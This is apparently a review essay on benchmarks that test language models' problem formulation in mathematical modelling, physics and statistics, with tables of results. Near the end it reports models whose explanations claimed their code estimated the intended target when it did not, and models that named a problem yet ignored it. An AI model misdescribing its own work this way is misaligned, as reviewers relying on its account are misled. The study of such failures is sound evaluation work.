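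A prize-winning paper can also be wrong. A 2024 CUMCM problem concerns a dragon dance in which performers carry a long chain of linked benches along a curved path. Some parts of the chain move faster than the head, and contestants must find the head's maximum speed if no handle may exceed 2 metres per second.

No handle may move faster than 2 metres per second, so if the fastest handle moves r times as fast as the head, the head's top speed is 2/r. The reference paper calculated r only at whole seconds and found a maximum of 1.422195, which gives a top speed of 1.406 metres per second. But the true maximum is 1.604793, at 14.48 seconds, between two of the paper's calculations. At the paper's speed, one handle would move at 1.406 × 1.605 ≈ 2.26 metres per second, which is over the limit. The correct top speed is 2/1.604793, or about 1.246 metres per second.

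Twelve of the evaluated models found the correct speed, but the benchmark gave them 49.82%. Two matched the paper's wrong answer and scored 100%. Wu and colleagues discovered the error while checking feasibility and corrected the reference.

The four models in the table appear to answer this problem correctly but still score only 83.4%, probably because some of the other prize-winning papers also gave different speeds. The problem has a definite answer, so counting each paper as a vote makes the score less accurate.

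### Units, scales and revealing labels

Many low scores on TB-MathModel came from differences in units or scale. In a problem about lampreys, some papers reported an index of host fish near 1,080, while language models reported a number between 0 and 1. When Wu and colleagues stopped scoring measures with no agreed unit, every system's score rose by 0.05 to 2.62 points. For another problem, the reference divided a region into a grid of 36 squares, while the models used hundreds of squares, which may well be the better model.

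The Juneau problem combines this difficulty with real differences of judgement. The table compares the reference paper with answers from three language models.

| | Reference paper | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on visitors | 11,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Fee per visitor | $55 | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| Sustainability score | 1.007 | 0.900 | 0.706 | 79.1 |

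Fable 5.1's sustainability score isn't a mistake, because its answer stated that it used a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers agree that the task should have specified a scale. The models' recommended limits and fees differ, and which are best depends on how the town values income against crowding. Yet all three models averaged 42.9% on the problem, which suggests that this average depends very little on the policies they chose.

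Specifying every unit and scale would make the scores more reliable, but it would also reveal more of the formulation. Agents already see the names of the fields they must fill in, so an agent that sees fields for a daily visitor limit and a visitor fee can infer that its plan should contain both. A student team would have had to decide which measures to model, and might have considered others, such as limiting the number of cruise ships or moving visitors to other sites.

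### What each method is good for

Checking numbers works better when a problem, like the dragon dance, has a nearly unique answer once it is understood. The check is easy to repeat, and it catches impossible results even in well-written answers. It can also find errors in the references. But it is a poor way to judge the choice of a goal, because the score mostly depends on how many prize-winning teams made the same choice.

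Grading reports is a better way to judge assumptions and goals than counting matches with prize-winning papers, provided that the criteria are specific to the problem and don't appear in the model's instructions. Suppose ten prize-winning papers dealt with the town's ambulance, and eight recommended parking it at the busy end to shorten the average wait. A language model that recommended the middle, arguing that nobody should wait ten minutes, would match only two of the papers, but a grader could give it credit for that argument.

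But the same grader might also accept a good argument with a wrong calculation. Software could catch this by solving the equations in the language model's report and comparing the result with the reported number. This check wouldn't need prize-winning papers, and the grader would still decide whether the equations suit the town.

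## Testing the choice of a physical model

Formulation in physics means choosing the system to study, the laws that apply to it and the details to leave out. A physicist may idealise a ball as a point, or approximate its flight by ignoring the air. Each choice has a range of validity, the conditions under which it gives a good enough answer.

Suppose someone throws a baseball from ground level at 45 degrees. Ignoring the air is reasonable if the drag on the ball is small compared with its weight:

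drag / weight = ½ρCAv² / mg

Here ρ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C is the drag coefficient (about 0.4), A is the ball's cross-section (0.0042 square metres), v is its speed, m is its mass (0.145 kilograms) and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared).

| Speed of throw | Drag as a share of weight at launch | Distance, ignoring air | Distance, with air |
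|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres per second | 2% | 2.55 metres | 2.51 metres |
| 40 metres per second | 113% | 163 metres | about 92 metres |

The approximation is off by 4 centimetres on a gentle toss and by about 70 metres on a very fast throw. But low speed alone doesn't justify it, because a table-tennis ball is so light that drag at 5 metres per second is 28% of its weight.

Textbook problems usually tell the student to ignore air resistance. A test of formulation has to leave that decision open.

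### Why high physics scores say little about formulation

Until recently, language models seemed to struggle even with well-specified physics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the low scores were accurate. A team of faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed six leading benchmarks. Three consist mostly of undergraduate and olympiad-style problems. Experts wrote the other three, which include problems up to research level.

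For four of the benchmarks, the team reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. In 143 cases (57%) the question or its answer key was faulty, and in another 95 (38%) the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 12 failures (5%) were real errors by the language model. In one case the grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

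The team excluded the faulty questions from these four benchmarks. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them and repaired the faulty ones when they could. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over repeated attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before, % | Score after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
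| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

Some of the increase comes from how the team selected the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team removed 86 of the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and none of the 104 that the model had solved at least once. Faulty questions that the model happened to get "right" therefore stayed in. Two reviewers examined each of 196 cases and disagreed about the cause of the failure in 56 of them, so a third reviewer had to decide.

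The CritPt result is more convincing because the team reviewed 56 of the 70 questions regardless of how the model had done on them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs to the wording. The official answers aren't public, so the specialists worked out their own. Anthropic separately corrected CritPt and measured 88.4% for its Fable 5.1 model, which supports the finding.

Ansari and colleagues conclude that the best models now solve well-defined physics problems with near-perfect accuracy. That is fair for most of these benchmarks, but making a problem well defined often removes the need to formulate it. One UGPhysics question concerns a particle that a spring pulls back to its resting position while friction slows it down. The task is to decide whether the particle can get back sooner if friction is below a certain level. The answer key had "no", and GPT-5.6-Sol answered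 "yes". With less friction the particle can arrive sooner but swing past, so the answer depends on whether overshooting is acceptable, which the question didn't specify. The team removed the question as faulty.

Another question required an electron's flight time but didn't give its speed or the distance. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time couldn't be determined, and the grader marked it wrong because the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds. Noticing missing information is an important part of formulation, but the cleaned benchmark doesn't test that either.

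Some of the remaining failures come from applying a correct rule outside its range of validity. GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. In one of them, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. The rule describes the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times, so using it this way requires a further assumption.

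### Scoring the set-up separately

In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score the set-up of a physics problem separately from the calculation. They were concerned about "modelling drift", their term for a language model changing the premises of a problem without saying so and then solving a different one.

In the main example, a spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then follows a quarter-circle of radius R through an electric field. A language model's solution put A and B at different heights, although the rail was horizontal. This led to v² = −gR, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The model then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, instead of checking the heights.

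To make such mistakes visible, Yang and colleagues have the language model write a "modelling block" before it solves anything. The block has five parts:

- **Objects:** the things involved and the forces acting on them
- **Constraints:** the stated and implied conditions
- **Representation:** a way to organise the problem, such as coordinates or a timeline
- **Mapping:** the equations that follow from the conditions
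- **Plan:** what to solve for, and with which law

GPT-4o-mini then extracts three kinds of facts from the block and from a reference based on the known solution. The first kind records which law governs which quantity, the second which quantity links two equations, and the third which assumption an equation depends on. For each kind, the method calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P and R are precision and recall, the measures that Refai and Ahmed used to compare constraints with a reference. The final score is the average of the three F1 scores.

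Suppose a block about the thrown baseball has all the right laws and links but gives only one of two required assumptions. Its F1 scores are 1, 1 and 0.67, for an average of 0.89. If the missing assumption is that the ball moves slowly enough to ignore the air, the block could get this high score despite an error of 70 metres. The method can also penalise good work, since someone who uses Newton's laws where the reference uses conservation of energy will match fewer facts.

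Yang and colleagues trained small language models using the score as a reward, along with rewards for correct answers and for calculations that obeyed physical laws. On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.0% before training and 47.9% after. Rewarding only correct answers gave 32.8%, and rewarding modelling blocks as well gave 44.0%. These results are good evidence that small models lose many marks through poor set-ups, though larger models may lose fewer.

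The researchers also replaced their measure with an LLM judge that rated each block from 1 to 5. The table shows PhysReason scores after training with each method.

| Model in training | Model that extracts facts or judges | Fact matching, % | LLM judge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 44.0 |
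| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.0 | 40.2 |

With GPT-4o-mini the difference is 0.8 points, which is smaller than the 1.8-point spread between three repeats of the same training (47.3% to 49.1%), so the two methods are about equally good. Fact matching may have an advantage when the scoring model is weak, perhaps because extracting facts is easier than judging physics. The comparison shows only which reward trains better. To find out which method recognises a good set-up, the researchers would have had to compare the scores with physicists' opinions.

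The design improves on the ContextMATH test, in which Cao and colleagues asked for the formulation and the answer in separate runs. Here both come from the same run, so a tester can see whether an error arose in the formulation or in the solving. In two attempts at a version of the rail problem, the language model correctly identified all the forces. In one, it then found the right final speed, √(3gR). In the other, it correctly cancelled the vertical forces but left out the work done by the horizontal force, a solving error that gave √(gR).

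### Building a model from a description and measurements

Engineers often have to work out which physical effects matter in a device from some measurements and an incomplete description. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave this job to sixteen language models working as agents. The agents built physical models in Modelica, a language for describing machines as connected components such as springs, masses and motors.

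Four of the five systems were simulated: a mass on a spring, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-powered drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet. The descriptions left out important effects, which the agents had to infer from the data. For example, the description of the mass didn't mention damping, and the description of the sled didn't mention friction.

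For the simulated systems, Frochte and Schmidt compared each physical model's typical error with the noise in the measurements:

r = (root mean square error) / (standard deviation of the noise)

A physical model passed if r was at most √2 on every experiment supplied with the task. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the systematic error, so this limit allows a systematic error no larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The agents also had to build the physics from standard library components.

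Seven of the language models never met the accuracy limit. The other nine made 138 attempts on the simulated systems, of which 80 (58%) succeeded. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol solved all four systems every time. The magnet had a different test, based on features such as how quickly it closed, and 14 of 35 attempts passed.

In 39 of the 58 failures on the simulated systems, the agent submitted a physical model that did not match even the data it had used for fitting. The data listed, at regular intervals, the force or voltage applied to the device. Many of these failures occurred because the agent joined the readings with straight lines, which turned a sudden push into a gradual one. On the first two systems, 17 of the 22 poor fits contained this mistake, and none of the 38 successful attempts did. In 16 cases, the fitting software partly compensated for the mistake by choosing a mass that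 was off by 1 to 2.6%.

The agents hadn't been told the accuracy limit. Frochte and Schmidt repeated some of the tasks on which two of the language models had done badly, this time stating the limit. The agents then succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts, compared with none of 9 under the original instructions.

In a more worrying case, Qwen3.8, the smallest openly available language model in the study, produced a simulated drive train that passed the accuracy test, matching every measurement to within 1.03 times the noise. It also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But in the first experiment, its motor delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy in twenty seconds while taking in only 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy.

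In a motor of this kind, the same constant k relates voltage to speed and torque to current. The motor produces a voltage of kω at speed ω and a torque of ki at current i. The electrical power it converts (voltage times current) and the mechanical power it produces (torque times speed) are therefore both kωi. Qwen3.8 fitted k separately for voltage and torque and got 0.614 and 1.158, so the motor in its model produces 1.158/0.614 ≈ 1.89 times as much mechanical power as the electrical power it converts.

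The measurements couldn't reveal this. The current follows the equation

L × (rate of change of i) = U − Ri − kω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. If U, R, L and this k are all too small by the same factor, the current doesn't change. The torque depends on the other constant, so the speed doesn't change either. Current and speed were the only measured outputs, and more measurements of them wouldn't have helped. Comparing the power going into the motor with the power coming out exposed the error immediately.

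This was one case among 68 physical models with a motor, so the study doesn't show that such errors are common. The submission would also have failed because its battery broke the rule about library components. But Frochte and Schmidt showed that replacing the battery with a permitted component would leave the equations unchanged. The physical model would then pass both the component rule and the accuracy test while still creating energy.

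### Finding the laws of altered worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out physical laws that don't hold in the real world, which makes it harder for them to rely on memory. It uses 22 simulated worlds. Some have invisible particles, for example, and in one the force between particles keeps reversing direction. In each of up to 16 rounds, the language model chooses where to place test particles and sees noisy records of their movement. It then submits a written explanation of the physics and a program that predicts the movement.

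Wiemann and colleagues score the program and the explanation separately. They test the program on new particles, and an LLM judge scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against criteria that people wrote for each world. Passing requires a program error below 10% of the normal variation in the particles' movement and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

| Language model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
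|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |

Wiemann and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.5 predicted best while Claude Opus 4.7 explained best. The difference between their explanation scores is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that prediction and explanation are separate abilities. The weaker models provide better evidence. GPT-5.4's prediction error was almost ten times that of GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-5.4's explanations scored twice as high.

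In one world, for example, the attraction between particles weakens unusually slowly with distance. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law, under which doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Its program predicted the test particles with an error of only 0.0005, but the judge gave its explanation 0.5 because it missed the slower weakening. At much greater distances, the proposed law would make the attraction too weak.

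In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave language models 10 to 12 observations in everyday language instead of simulated data. In the first world, a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so the object stops as soon as the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second.

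The language model first works out rules from the observations. It then rewrites them in a form others could use and states where they apply. Next, it predicts what happens in new situations, and finally it reviews its own work. Zhang calls the second stage "formulation", although choosing the rules in the first stage is closer to what a physicist does when formulating a problem.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every world five times. They passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 in the second and none in the third. Three of the failures in the first world were only for badly organised rules, so without that requirement the totals would be 9, 6 and 0.

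In the third world, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the models assumed that energy shrinks by 1% a second and calculated everything else from that. For example, suppose a spring swings 10 centimetres each way. If the swing shrinks by 1% a second, it is 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing is still about 6 centimetres, because a spring's energy depends on the square of the swing. The models used a relation from ordinary physics that none of the observations supported.

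The models were also poor at noticing their mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts with an error in the rules or predictions, the model's review reported no errors. But some of Zhang's criteria are very strict. Claude lost marks in Aristotle's world for saying that it would not assume a feather falls like an iron ball, because this revealed knowledge of modern physics. This criterion tests whether a model can suppress what it knows, which physicists rarely need to do.

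PhysGym, which Chen, Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to measure the effect of prior knowledge. It has 97 interactive problems in which testers can vary how much background information the language model gets. If a model scores lower with less background, it was probably relying on prior knowledge instead of its experiments. But Wiemann and colleagues point out that PhysGym names the variables the model can control and asks for a formula that connects them, so the model is given much of the problem's structure.

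A broader objection to using any of these tests to measure formulation is that they mostly reward discovering an unknown equation, while an engineer or physicist usually knows the relevant laws and has to decide which of them matter. Someone planning how to throw a table-tennis ball, for example, doesn't need to discover the law of air resistance but does need to know that air resistance matters. Altered worlds are designed to make this kind of knowledge less useful. DiscoverPhysics comes closer to testing formulation in worlds with an invisible particle, because the language model must decide what belongs in the system. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden features of this kind.

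### When a good fit stops being valid

A physical model can fit its data well only because the data cover a narrow range of conditions. A model that ignores air resistance, for example, works for a gentle toss but not for a fast throw. In one DiscoverPhysics run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured the world with the reversing force over long periods, noticed the reversals and found the law. In another run, it measured only short periods, during which the force hardly changed, and confidently submitted a law in which the force had constant strength. That law was a good approximation for a short time and wrong after that.

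The drive train in the Modelica study had a similar problem. Its simulated friction grew with speed, but physical models with constant friction also met the accuracy limit for passing. The two kinds of friction were hard to tell apart because the speed stayed within 15% of its average in every experiment. A statistical comparison would still have favoured the right model.

Testers can find such weaknesses by changing the device as well as the inputs. Frochte and Schmidt fitted a purely mathematical formula, with no physical parts, to the data for the mass on a spring. It passed the accuracy test and all five extra experiments. When they made the mass or the spring's stiffness 50% larger, the formula's error rose to between 274 and 387 times the noise. The formula has no term for the mass, so an engineer can't update it to match the changed device. The agents' physical models could be updated,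 and all 19 that had passed the accuracy test remained accurate.

A model with the right parts can still fail if the data never tested the law that connects them. When the researchers changed the sled in the same way, only 6 of the 19 physical models that had passed stayed within the limit on every experiment, because the original data had left the details of the friction uncertain.

A tester could also ask directly for a physical model's range of validity, for example by giving the language model the size and mass of several balls and asking when it is safe to ignore air resistance. If drag of up to a tenth of the ball's weight is acceptable, the limit is about 12 metres per second for the baseball and 3 for the table-tennis ball. These numbers are easy to check, and the language model has to choose the physics to reach them. The tester would still have supplied the tolerance, which in practice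 depends on what the throw is for.

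## Testing the choice of a statistical question

A statistical analysis can run without errors and fit its data well while estimating the wrong quantity. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with the same disease:

| Patients who survived | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All cases | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

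Hospital A does better with mild cases and with severe ones, but worse overall, because most of its patients are severely ill. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, explains that the comparisons only seem to conflict because they answer different questions. A patient choosing a hospital should compare survival among people who are equally ill. An official predicting how many deaths each hospital will register needs the overall rates. Every percentage in the table is correct, so an analyst couldn't work out which ones to use by checking the arithmetic.

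Checking that the code runs helps even less. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 100 simulated problems about cause and effect and compared each estimate with a reference analysis of the same data. Of the 426 programs that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed the comparison. In 40 of these, the estimate was off by more than 50%, and the other 26 produced no estimate that the grader could find. The 50% limit is generous, since it accepts any answer from 5 to 15 when the reference is 10. With a 10% limit, 27.2% of the programs failed.

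These failures can't be attributed to formulation alone, because every task specifies the research question in advance. The models still had to choose a research design, and that choice mattered. In a second experiment, based on 23 published papers, nine models recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of attempts when they chose the design, and in 51.5% when they were given the reference design. Some of this gain may come from technical conventions that Zhang and colleagues supplied with the reference design, such as how to calculate the standard error.

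### Matching problems to textbook categories

*Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tests an earlier step, in which the user has an informal goal and some data but hasn't said what kind of analysis to do. Its benchmark, StatFormBench, has 1,013 cases from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science examples. In the first subtask, the language model classifies the problem, using 20 broad types and 85 finer ones. In the second, it picks out the relevant variables and gives each one a role. In the hospital example, survival would be the outcome and the choice of hospital would be the possible cause.

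The researchers tested 14 language models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best classification score was 72.0% on the finer types, and the best score for overlap with the correct variables was 63.2. No model was consistently best at both subtasks, and more elaborate prompts gave small or inconsistent improvements.

StatFormBench comes closer to measuring formulation than most tests of statistical skill. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), for example, mainly tested whether language models could choose a method and apply it with software. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% on the questions with fixed answers. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' analyses of open-ended research questions with those of experts. Fewer than 35% of the statistical models that the AI systems proposed used the right concepts, but those systems are now very out of date.

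The main objection to StatFormBench is that its categories may not be the only defensible ones. If the question is "Which hospital is better?", one analyst might compare two proportions and ignore how ill the patients were, while another fits a regression that controls for it. The two analyses differ both in the type of problem and in the role they give to severity. If the question comes from a textbook chapter on comparing proportions, the chapter may determine the expected answer, even though the regression would probably be more useful to patients.

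Results from another benchmark suggest that a model can score much higher when graded only on the name of its strategy than when graded on its full specification. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to plan and carry out 174 analyses, most of them from published political science. The model named the right general strategy in 81% of cases, but its full specification was correct in only 38%.

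Much of that gap comes from regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. GPT-5.3 recognised the design in 42 of 44 cases, but only 5 of its specifications passed. In 28 cases it called the estimand a "local" average treatment effect where the key has "conditional". Sawarni and colleagues think the model confused the design with a different one. But researchers often describe an effect at a cutoff as local, so at least some of these answers may be the right quantity in different words. Across the benchmark, 83% of GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

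Other failures were more serious. In 42 cases, GPT-5.3 left out variables that the reference analysis controlled for. In a study of whether having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, it also missed the source of random variation the original researchers had used, the sex of the next-younger sibling. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key accepts only one strategy per question, though several may be defensible.

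### When past decisions change the data

A test can avoid arguments about labels by checking for one specific mistake. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) did this with decision dependency, the influence of past decisions on recorded outcomes.

One setting is a child-welfare hotline. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and families they investigate may receive help such as counselling and home visits. The agency wants a predictive model to help staff identify children at high risk. Its records show whether someone called about the same child again within six months.

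Suppose the records contain 100 similar calls. Staff investigated 50, and 5 of those (10%) were followed by another call. Of the 50 they didn't investigate, 20 (40%) were. A predictive model trained on all the records gives a new call of this kind the average risk, 25%. But if the two groups of families were comparable, the risk without an investigation is 40%, and the average is lower because the investigations prevented some repeat calls.

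This can put the wrong families first. Suppose that in another group of calls, 30% lead to a repeat whether or not staff investigate. The predictive model ranks these families above the first group because 30% is higher than 25%, although the first group is in more danger if nobody acts.

The usual accuracy tests would make this worse. If the tester scores predictions by their average squared error on the first 100 calls, counting a repeat call as 1 and no repeat as 0, predicting 25% for everyone gives an error of 0.1875, and predicting 40% gives 0.21. Staff need the 40% prediction, but it looks less accurate because the test data include the effects of past investigations.

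### The target and how to estimate it

Let X be what staff know about a call before they decide. T is 1 if they investigate and 0 if they don't, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome that would occur without an investigation. Zhang and Coston's target is E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among cases with the same X. A predictive model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], which mixes the two groups:

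E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0]

= 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25

For the calls that staff investigated, nobody can observe Y(0). The analyst has to infer it from the other calls:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0] = 0.40

The first equality assumes *conditional ignorability*, which means that among calls with the same X, the decision to investigate is unrelated to what would happen without an investigation. This fails if staff chose which calls to investigate based on something alarming they heard on the phone that never reached the database. If the 50 calls they investigated would otherwise have had a 60% chance of a repeat, the average risk without an investigation is 50%, not 40%, but the recorded data would be the same.

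The second equality only requires that the outcome recorded for an uninvestigated call is that call's outcome without an investigation. The calculation also requires *overlap*, meaning that staff left some calls of every relevant kind uninvestigated. If they always investigated when a child had previously been removed from home, the records contain no direct evidence about what happens to such children without an investigation.

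Zhang and Coston's scoring rules list three procedures that estimate the target under these assumptions:

- **Train only on cases without the intervention.** In the example, this uses the 50 calls with 20 repeats and gives 40%.
- **Train on all cases with T as an input, then set T to 0 for every prediction.** The predictive model learns separate risks of 10% and 40%, and reports 40%.
- **Weight the cases.** Each uninvestigated call gets a weight of 1 / P(T = 0 | X), which is 2 here, and each investigated call gets 0. The 20 repeats then count as 40 out of 100.

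A similar-looking method is to weight both groups so that each represents all 100 calls, and then train on them together. This is useful for measuring the average effect of an intervention, but it fails here because the investigated calls still count, so the result is 25% again.

### Eleven models and seven prompts

Zhang and Coston tested eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each received a description of the task, a list of the variables and ten example records, and had to write Python code for a predictive model. There were three settings:

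| Setting | Past decision | Target | Share who received the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Investigate a call | Risk of another call without an investigation | About 51% |
| Healthcare | Enrol a patient in a care programme | Cost of care without enrolment | About 0.9% |
| Employment | Enrol a jobseeker in training | Earnings without training | About 9.9% |

Each prompt had seven versions with different amounts of help. The study used two versions of the child-welfare data and ran every prompt 30 times, which produced 9,240 responses. The main results use the simpler version of the data.

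Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code used an acceptable procedure. A researcher checked samples of its decisions and agreed with 104 of the 105 in the main sample for the newer models, so this measure appears reliable. The researchers didn't run the code, so a program with the right procedure could still crash or predict badly.

The table shows the percentage of responses with an acceptable procedure.

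| Help in the prompt | Older: child welfare | Older: health | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: health | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How decisions affect outcomes | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with the target in a few words | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| The same, with the target in more detail | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
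| Target in symbols, with conditional ignorability | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target in symbols, assumption and instruction | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without help, the newer models were right in 34 of 150 child-welfare responses, 3 of 150 healthcare responses and 117 of 150 employment responses. When the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes, they were right in 448 of 450 responses. They clearly had the technical knowledge, but success after a hint doesn't necessarily show understanding.

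The hint is more revealing than its label implies. The child-welfare version says that screening "may have protective effects" and that the language model can use the screening column in the learning process. It also says that the finished predictive model can't use the screening decision as an input, because staff make that decision later. The hint therefore identifies the source of the problem and the column needed to fix it, leaving the language model to work out a procedure.

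The averages also hide large differences in models' ability to notice the problem unprompted, even among models released within months of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the newer models' 34 correct child-welfare responses without help, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced none. On the second version of the data, Opus 5.5 was right 29 times out of 30, and the other two were again never right.

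The older models differed just as sharply once they had the hint. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were right in 89 of 90 child-welfare responses, while GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right in 2 of 90, so none was close to the 51% average.

GPT-5.6 Sol also declined 43 times to build a tool that ranks individual children, and instead offered code for overall statistics, such as the rate of repeat calls after each kind of screening decision. Zhang and Coston reasonably exclude these responses because they contain no procedure to score. But deciding whether to rank children at all is part of formulating the problem, and the study's measure doesn't capture that decision.

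The healthcare scores treat every use of the wrong procedure as equally bad, although the resulting error could be small. Suppose enrolment in the care programme cuts a patient's annual cost by $3,000. With 9 patients in 1,000 enrolled, this lowers the overall average by only $27. The programme may enrol a far larger share of very ill patients, and if it enrols half of them, their average cost falls by $1,500. The mistake therefore matters most for the patients the programme is meant to find. The low enrolment rate may also have made the problem harder to notice, since ten random records would usually include no enrolled patients.

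### Naming the problem without fixing it

The newer models often described decision dependency in their explanations and then wrote code that ignored it. Without a hint, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses (86 of 150), 40% of healthcare responses (60 of 150) and 14% of employment responses (21 of 150). These figures are less certain than those for the code, because the judge agreed with the researcher less often on whether a response had named the problem (95 of 105 cases).

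In child welfare, the newer models named the problem in 120 responses, but only 34 of those had correct code. None of their other responses had correct code. GPT-6 Astra named the problem in 28 of 30 responses and Sonnet 5.5 in 29 of 30, but neither ever wrote correct code.

Many of these responses did disclose this limitation. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response warned that its code did not estimate the risk without intervention. One response from GPT-6 Astra described its predictions as estimates of risk under past screening practices. All 21 employment cases included such a warning, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare cases did.

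A warning helps a reader who knows how to act on it, but the agency would use the numbers, which would still rank families who respond well to help too low. An accurate explanation may also help little if analysts tend to accept the choices an AI system makes for them.

Zhang and Coston separately counted misleading responses. Most of these described their code as estimating the intended target when it did not. In one child-welfare response, the code trained a model on all the calls, but the response described it as ranking cases by their risk "if a case were not screened in". Such claims appeared in only 5 of the newer models' 450 responses without a hint and 2 of their 1,350 responses with the three plain-language hints.

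For the older models, these hints raised the rate of misleading responses from 3.8% to 8.1%. Sonnet 4.6 alone accounted for 66 of the 131 cases. A hint that describes the goal probably gives a weak model the words to claim success even when it can't write the code. A reviewer who relied on the model's explanation would then be worse off than if the model had received no hint.

The prompt strongly affected whether the language models stated the assumptions behind their correct code. When it told them to train only on untreated cases, almost all of them did so, but only 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named an assumption such as conditional ignorability. When the prompt instead described how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child-welfare responses that the judge scored on this point. In the hotline example,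 an agency that gave only the instruction might trust the 40% figure without asking whether staff had information that wasn't in the database.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked the six older models about their own child-welfare code. They explained that services could distort the predictions, and asked for a confidence percentage, or "N/A" if the code didn't try to avoid this. The models answered "N/A" for 306 of 410 responses with the wrong procedure, so they could often recognise the omission when prompted. But they also answered "N/A" for 104 of 830 responses with the right procedure. When the researchers asked for a category such as "somewhat confident" instead of a percentage, the models picked one in 331 cases where they had answered "N/A" to the percentage question. Asking a model about its own formulation is therefore a poor substitute for reading the code.

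### Was the employment problem familiar?

Without a hint, the newer models did far better on employment than on the other settings. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data helped. The employment records come from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training experiment that researchers have used for decades to compare methods of estimating an intervention's effect. If a language model was trained on this literature, its training data included many analyses that separate workers who received the job training from those who did not.

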